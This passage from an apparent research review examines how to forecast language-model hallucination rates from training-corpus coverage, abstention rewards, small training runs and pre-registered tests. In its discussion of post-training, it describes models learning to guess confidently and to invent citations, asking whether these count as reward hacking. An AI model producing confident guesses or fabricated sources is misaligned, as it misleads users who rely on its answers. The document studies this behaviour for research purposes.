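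*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward formula by averaging the reward for answering or abstaining over many possible confidence thresholds. After training, a program can compare the model's stated confidence with whatever threshold the user wants and withhold the answer if the confidence is lower.

This reward does not discourage guessing by itself. If the model states its confidence accurately, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p², which is never below zero, so even a very unlikely answer is worth giving. The raw share of errors should therefore stay about the same. Whether hallucination falls depends on whether users see the stated confidence and whether a false answer given with 5% confidence still counts as being presented as fact.

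### Does grading explain too much?

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors arise in pretraining because of calibration and survive post-training because models are rewarded for guessing. This is their reply to the objection that grading cannot be to blame, since base models hallucinate before anyone has rewarded them for answering.

The reply fits Wei and colleagues' results. Before the experiment, both of their models guessed on more than three-quarters of the questions they did not get right, and the two-way reward raised this to nearly 100%. However, both models had already been post-trained, so the starting rate does not show how much of the guessing came from pretraining.

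Evidence on released models is harder to interpret. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested 12 versions of open models from different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three base models. A simple scoring model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations, scored the post-trained outputs higher 86% of the time.

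These results would be expected if post-training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. But post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, which could produce the same results, because a model that ignores a request for sources will not invent any. Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting data, that the increase would be largest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it was not. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is a possible but unproven cause, because the study did not change the reward during training. Wei and colleagues did change it, so their experiment is much stronger evidence that rewards can cause guessing, though not that they caused it in any particular commercial model.

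The type of training is also a poor predictor of how often a model will guess. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. The later reasoning model o4-mini declined almost none. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether the guessing rate will rise or fall from knowing only that a developer will use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

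### Using the reward as a predictor

The reward rule and the post-training questions are more useful for the forecast than the type of training, because a developer knows both in advance. The rule sets a threshold for the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The developer can estimate how many questions fall below it by sampling many answers to each one from the starting model and using the share of right answers to approximate that chance.

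Suppose the model has a 90% chance on 40 of 100 questions, a 60% chance on 30 and a 5% chance on the other 30. If training produces the best policy for each penalty, the expected results are:

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | False | Abstentions | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55.5 | 44.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 16 | 30 | 35% |
| 3 | 75% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% |

This forecast depends on the model's chance of being right as well as the penalty. With the same penalty of 1, Qwen3.5-4B abstained on about 6% of maths problems and Qwen2.5 7B on 68.5% of factual questions, because their chances of being right were so different.

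The experiments support the order of the rows in the invented example more strongly than the exact numbers. A model can get better at some questions during training, which makes estimates from the starting model out of date. Wei and colleagues offer this to explain why their three-way reward worked no better when it also used information about which questions the starting model could answer. The model may also fail to recognize which questions it is likely to get wrong.

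Grading errors also change the confidence threshold for answering. With a nominal penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a judge that accepts 10% of them as right lowers the threshold from 50% to 44%. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model judges sometimes accept wrong answers, especially long ones.

Many rewards come from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer, so they have no written penalty. A developer can still estimate the threshold by using that model to score examples of right answers, false answers and abstentions. If the average scores were 8, 5 and 3, the formula would give a threshold below zero, so the developer should expect training to encourage guessing on every question.

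## Combining the estimates and testing the forecast

Suppose a developer wants to forecast a planned model's error share on a benchmark of short factual questions, each with one right answer. The developer needs to estimate how many answers the model will lack and how often it will guess when it lacks one.

### A worked forecast

The developer searches the corpus for the fact behind each question. Half the questions are about common facts, 30% are about rare facts, and 20% are about facts the corpus does not state. The developer expects the model to recall 95% of the common facts and 50% of the rare ones, based on the planned model size and the number of exposures to each fact.

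| Facts | Share of questions | Expected recall | Share of all questions with a missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50% | 95% | 2.5% |
| Rare | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Absent | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

If guesses are never right, the error share is 37.5% multiplied by the guessing rate. A model that guesses at 80% of the missing answers answers 30% of all questions incorrectly and abstains on 7.5%. A model that guesses at 20% of them answers 7.5% incorrectly and abstains on 30%.

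A base model that always guesses would get 37.5% of its answers wrong. For a singleton rate of 20%, the theory of Kalai and colleagues gives a minimum error of roughly 20%. The model's error is higher because it also fails to learn some facts that the corpus states. If the benchmark asks about facts as often as the source states them, the singleton rate should be close to the share of absent facts, so the developer can check the corpus search against it.

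The assumption that guesses are never right is nearly true for birthdays but not for every kind of question. Uzunoglu and colleagues contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, which follow from rules. For example, a model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 even if that comparison appears in no document. Other facts fall between the two, such as a surname or a country that a model may guess from clues in the question. The developer can estimate how often such guesses succeed by testing an earlier model on facts absent from that model's corpus.

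### Which inputs come from the data

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the forecast of 30%.

| Input | Source of the estimate | Change | New error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of absent facts | corpus search | 25% instead of 20%, with fewer rare facts | 32% |
| Recall of rare facts | corpus counts, model size and exposures | 60% instead of 50% | 27.6% |
| Chance that a guess is right | type of question | 10% instead of 0% | 27% |
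| Guessing rate | post-training rewards and questions | 20% instead of 80% | 7.5% |

The guessing rate matters most to the forecast and depends least on the corpus. A developer who has not decided how to reward abstention should therefore publish a forecast for each likely reward instead of a single one.

Comparing two corpora might be easier, because the same post-training would follow either one. Suppose a second corpus covers half of the facts absent from the first, so that 40% of the questions concern rare facts and 10% absent ones. The model then lacks 32.5% of the answers instead of 37.5%. If it guesses 80% of the time when it lacks the answer, the share of all questions it answers wrongly falls from 30% to 26%.

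But the guessing rate may differ between rare and absent facts. On HalluHard, models tended to hallucinate about obscure real items and abstain on made-up ones. If a model guesses at 90% of the missing answers about common and rare facts but only 30% of those about absent facts, the error share is 21.75% with the first corpus and 23.25% with the second. The model trained on the second corpus has learned more facts but makes more false statements, because the extra documents make some subjects familiar to it but it doesn't learn the facts about them. A developer should therefore estimate the guessing rate separately for each group.

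### Replacing assumptions with small training runs

Small training runs can replace the assumed recall figures with measurements. The developer trains several small models on samples of each candidate corpus, asks them the benchmark's questions, and measures recall for each frequency group. A fact that appears 100 times in the full corpus will appear about ten times in a 10% sample, so the developer should group facts by how often they appear during the small run.

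The developer then has to extrapolate to the planned size, and the forecast depends on the choice of curve. The invented figures below compare a logistic (S-shaped) curve with a straight line, both plotted against the logarithm of model size.

| Parameters | Measured recall of rare facts | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 300 million | 10% | 10% | 12% |
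| 1 billion | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 billion | not yet trained | 54% | 35% |

Both curves fit the small models well, but at a guessing rate of 80%, the first gives the planned model an error share of 29% and the second gives 34%. A fourth run at 3 billion parameters would help decide between them.

The developer can also put small models through the planned post-training and count their false answers and abstentions directly. These guessing rates may not carry over to larger models. In the experiments by Shi, Zhao and Song, the smallest model needed far more unanswerable training problems than the others to learn to abstain.

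### Whether small models rank datasets correctly

To choose between corpora, a developer needs to rank them correctly but doesn't need the exact error share for each. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how well small models can be used to rank corpora. They trained 1,050 models, using three random starting points for each combination of 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The corpora differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates.

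The researchers ranked the 25 corpora by the scores of models with 150 million parameters. This ranking correctly predicted the better corpus for a 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Each small model took about 2% of the computation of a large one. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes predicted no better with the same amount of computation.

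The results varied greatly between benchmarks. Very small models were enough to rank corpora on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings were hardly better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves. Rankings are more reliable when scores differ widely between corpora but little between repeated runs on the same corpus. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between repeated runs was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora on most benchmarks. A single run therefore cannot confirm a forecast that one corpus will beat another by one percentage point.

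Magnusson and colleagues often got better rankings by measuring the probability that a small model assigned to the right answer, instead of checking whether it chose that answer. On two programming benchmarks, this raised the share of correct decisions from near chance to about 80%. A forecaster could do the same with facts, since a small model may give the right birthday a higher probability than other dates long before it can reliably state that date.

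*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every corpus at a given size, but developers normally adjust the settings to the data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed that adjusting the settings can change how corpora rank. The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how much the model's parameters change at each training step. Raising it slightly reversed the ranking of a web corpus and a version of it with stricter duplicate removal.

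Wang and colleagues then compared small models' rankings of 23 datasets with the rankings by larger models whose settings had been tuned for each dataset. The rank correlation rose from below 0.75 with standard learning rates to above 0.92 with much lower ones. They recommend learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual for such comparisons. This advice may not suit a forecast of recall, because a model that changes so little at each step will probably memorize few rare facts.

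In fine-tuning, too, rankings of training data carry over imperfectly from small models to larger ones. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares seven selections of training data on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The best two selections for the small model were also the best two for the large one, in reverse order, but the third-best fell to fifth. The top three scores for the large model were within 0.2 points of each other, although one of those selections had scored about 6 points below the best for the small model.

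None of these studies measured hallucination. *DataDecide* used ten multiple-choice benchmarks, on which a model cannot abstain, and Wang and colleagues used loss and five similar benchmarks. Their results support using small runs to compare what models learn, but provide no evidence about guessing. The *DataDecide* models are public, so researchers could test their factual recall without pretraining new models. They would still have to post-train the models to learn much about abstention.

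### Facts that small models do not learn at all

A small model may learn almost nothing from a dataset that would be useful to a larger one. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people with educational web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% or less of the mixture, but about 80% when they made up 40%. Recall jumped similarly when the researchers kept the mixture fixed and increased the model's size.

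Longer training hardly improved recall below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. Lu and Zhang's smaller model reached 80% recall after about 100 exposures, but in a much shorter run with only 20,000 people. Predicting recall from the number of exposures therefore also requires knowing what else is in the training data.

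Gu, Lyu and colleagues attribute the jump to competition for storage. A model with limited capacity reduces its loss most by storing the information that most improves its predictions for the space it takes up. The web text takes priority, and the biographies become worth storing only when the model is large enough or they make up enough of the data.

A developer can't predict the jump in recall by extrapolating from small models whose recall is near zero. Measuring probabilities instead of counting right answers may not help, since the researchers found the same kind of jump in the loss. However, the threshold, which is the smallest share of biographies that a model will learn from, falls as a power law as the model grows. The researchers found the same relationship for facts from Wikipedia. A developer could therefore measure the threshold at several small model sizes and extrapolate that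 instead of recall.

### How to test a forecast

The developer should write the forecast down before training the model, as a single figure with a range. The record should also include the questions, the prompt, the decoding settings (the rules for choosing each token) and the grading method. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such precautions, though it covers forecasts of loss and reward, not hallucination. Its forecasters saw the first 20% of a training run and predicted the rest, giving a low, middle and high estimate for each point.

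In one study, researchers recorded hashes of most of their test sets before testing any forecaster. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. A developer could publish the hash of a hallucination forecast before training and the forecast itself afterwards, which would show that nobody had altered it.

The test should use facts that the developer did not use to fit the forecast, including entire topics. Questions about the same topic share vocabulary and sources, so a formula fitted to half of them may do well on the other half but fail on other topics. A formula may also work only for the models it was fitted to, so the test should include new models. Smith and colleagues fitted their formula to 384 combinations of 16 models and 24 topics. If a tester set aside a random tenth of these combinations, nearly every model and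 topic in the test would also be in the data used for fitting. Setting aside all the Qwen models, or all the topics in one field, would be a much harder test.

The developer also needs a baseline, a simple forecast that the full one should beat. A forecast based on model size alone is a good choice, because size can make a poor forecast look impressive. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that size explains 97.6% of the variation in final loss among the *DataDecide* models. But a forecast based only on size gives the same result for all 25 corpora, so the developer cannot use it to choose between them. The choice of corpus explains 99.2% of the variation among models of the same size. For factual recall, where size alone explained 42% of the variation in Smith and colleagues' data, a data-based forecast could improve more on the baseline.

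Zhao and colleagues use a skill score to measure such improvements:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline).

Suppose the worked forecast predicts an error share of 30%, the size-only baseline predicts 36%, and the model's actual error share is 26%. The forecast is off by 4 percentage points and the baseline by 10, so the skill is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A skill of 0 means the forecast was no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means it was worse. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, where the baseline repeated the last observed value, the best language model had a skill of 0.66 on smooth loss curves but only 0.43 on rewards in reinforcement learning. This is a reason to expect that the guessing rate, which depends heavily on reinforcement learning, will be hard to forecast.

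The share of unknown facts would be a better baseline for a fine-tuning forecast, and a developer could use it to check whether projection difference adds any information.

A good test checks how well the forecast ranks individual facts as well as how well it predicts the average rate. To score the ranking, the tester pairs a question the model answered correctly with one it did not, and checks whether the forecast gave the first a higher chance of recall. If the worked forecast were exactly right about each group, it would rank about 91% of such pairs correctly, counting ties as half. Real counts can do much worse. The phrase counts that Zhang and colleagues took from RedPajama's corpus ranked only about 60% of pairs correctly.

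### How forecasts fail

A forecast can get the average right by accident. In the worked example, the model might recall 89% of the common facts instead of the predicted 95%, and 60% of the rare ones instead of 50%. It would still lack 37.5% of the answers, because the two errors cancel. On a benchmark with a larger share of common facts, the same forecast would be too optimistic. Reporting the result for each frequency group would reveal the errors.

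Even when the group averages are right, predictions for single facts can be poor. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* combines corpus counts with model size by adjusting a fact's mutual information score, which the researchers scale to between 0 and 1:

adjusted score = (mutual information score)^(1 + 1/P),

where P is the number of parameters in billions. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.25 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.47 for one with 13 billion. The adjusted score explained 84–86% of the variation in average accuracy between groups of facts. For single facts, however, the typical error was still 21 to 24 percentage points, hardly better than without the adjustment for size.

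Counting how often the model's answer appears in the corpus can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that very frequent answers were often wrong, probably because the model was repeating a stock phrase. Among less frequent answers, those with higher counts were more likely to be correct.

A formula may also fail on a new family of models. Smith and colleagues' formula explained 60% of the variation across four families, while model size explained 74–94% of the variation in average quality within single families. The single-family figures are higher partly because they average over topics and cover only three to six models each. Llama models scored above the overall trend and Gemma and Qwen models scored below it, so a formula fitted only to Llama would have overestimated the others.

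Very small models can also distort the slope. In the Qwen3 family, quality rose by 0.37 for each tenfold increase in size, compared with 0.22 to 0.24 in the other three families. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to the smallest Qwen3 model, which mostly filled in templates instead of recalling papers. It gave "Smith" as a first author's surname in all 24 topics. Extrapolating from such a model would make further increases in size look more useful than they are.

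Changing the prompt or decoding method can change the error share even when the model stays the same. Hron and colleagues' largest model, for example, made far fewer errors when it always chose the most likely token. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the law of knowledge overshadowing, asked GPT-4o about a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat, which normally has an even chance of survival, is already dead when placed in the box. GPT-4o correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but answered 50% when the prompt described the contents of the box at greater length.

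Averaging over many prompts makes the measurement depend less on any one wording. The closed-book study used 20 wordings for each fact and ran each wording 20 times. A developer whose users will see one answer to one wording should also test under those conditions, because the average can hide large differences.

### The effect of retrieval

Retrieval tools such as web search can supply facts that the corpus lacks, so a forecast based only on the corpus may greatly overestimate errors. Suppose a search tool finds the answers to 70% of the questions the model cannot answer, and the model uses those answers correctly 90% of the time. The model can then answer 63% of those questions, which reduces the missing share from 37.5% to 13.9%. At a guessing rate of 80%, the error share falls from 30% to 11%. If misleading pages also cause false answers to 2% of the questions the model would have answered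 correctly, the error share is about 12%.

In the *NanoKnow* experiments, Gu and colleagues gave nanochat models of three sizes a passage from the models' training corpus that contained the answer. On the questions people had typed into Google, this raised accuracy to 2.4 times its original level in the smallest models, 2.1 times in the middle size and 1.9 times in the largest. Retrieval therefore narrows the relative gap between small and large models, which makes size a weaker predictor.

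Even with a passage to read, the models were more accurate on questions whose answers were in the training corpus, though those questions may also be easier. On SQuAD, whose questions people wrote about particular Wikipedia passages, every model did better with the original passage than with one from the web corpus. A real search tool would also have to find a suitable passage, so it could help less than the supplied passages did.

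A model can become more accurate overall and still make more errors of some kinds. On HalluHard, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate but slightly raised its rate in programming. Search results may also change how often a model guesses. For example, finding a page about the right person that omits their birthday could make the model more likely to guess the date. A developer should therefore make one forecast without tools, to test the estimates from the corpus, and another with the tools users will have.

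### Explaining old results and predicting new ones

Researchers fitted many of the formulas in this field to models that already existed. The closed-book study, for example, set out to predict accuracy using only information available before training. Its inputs (corpus counts and model size) meet that condition, but the researchers fitted the equation that converts them into an accuracy figure after training and testing the models. Smith and colleagues also fitted their formula to existing models. Either formula could make a real prediction if someone applied it, unchanged, to a model that had not yet been trained.

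The law of knowledge overshadowing comes closer to a prediction, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to some models and tested it on others, and the test measured a kind of hallucination. However, they had built the datasets themselves and so knew every frequency exactly, which nobody does for a web corpus.

| Work | What it predicted | Test | Measured false answers and abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
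| Magnusson and colleagues | which corpus gives higher benchmark scores | small models' rankings against those of larger models | no |
| *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* | recall of facts | fit to models already trained | no |
| Smith and colleagues | quality of references | fit to models already trained | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | how often a common answer displaces a rarer one | law from one set of models applied to another | only one type of false answer |

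Developers can record a forecast before a large model is finished. OpenAI reported that it registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before training ended. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* points out that the company did not explain its method in detail.

No research paper appears to contain a comparable forecast of hallucination that was recorded before a large model's training and checked after it. Developers may have made such forecasts privately. Researchers have tested several parts of the calculation separately, but the accuracy of the whole calculation, from corpus counts to the error share of a finished assistant, is still unknown.
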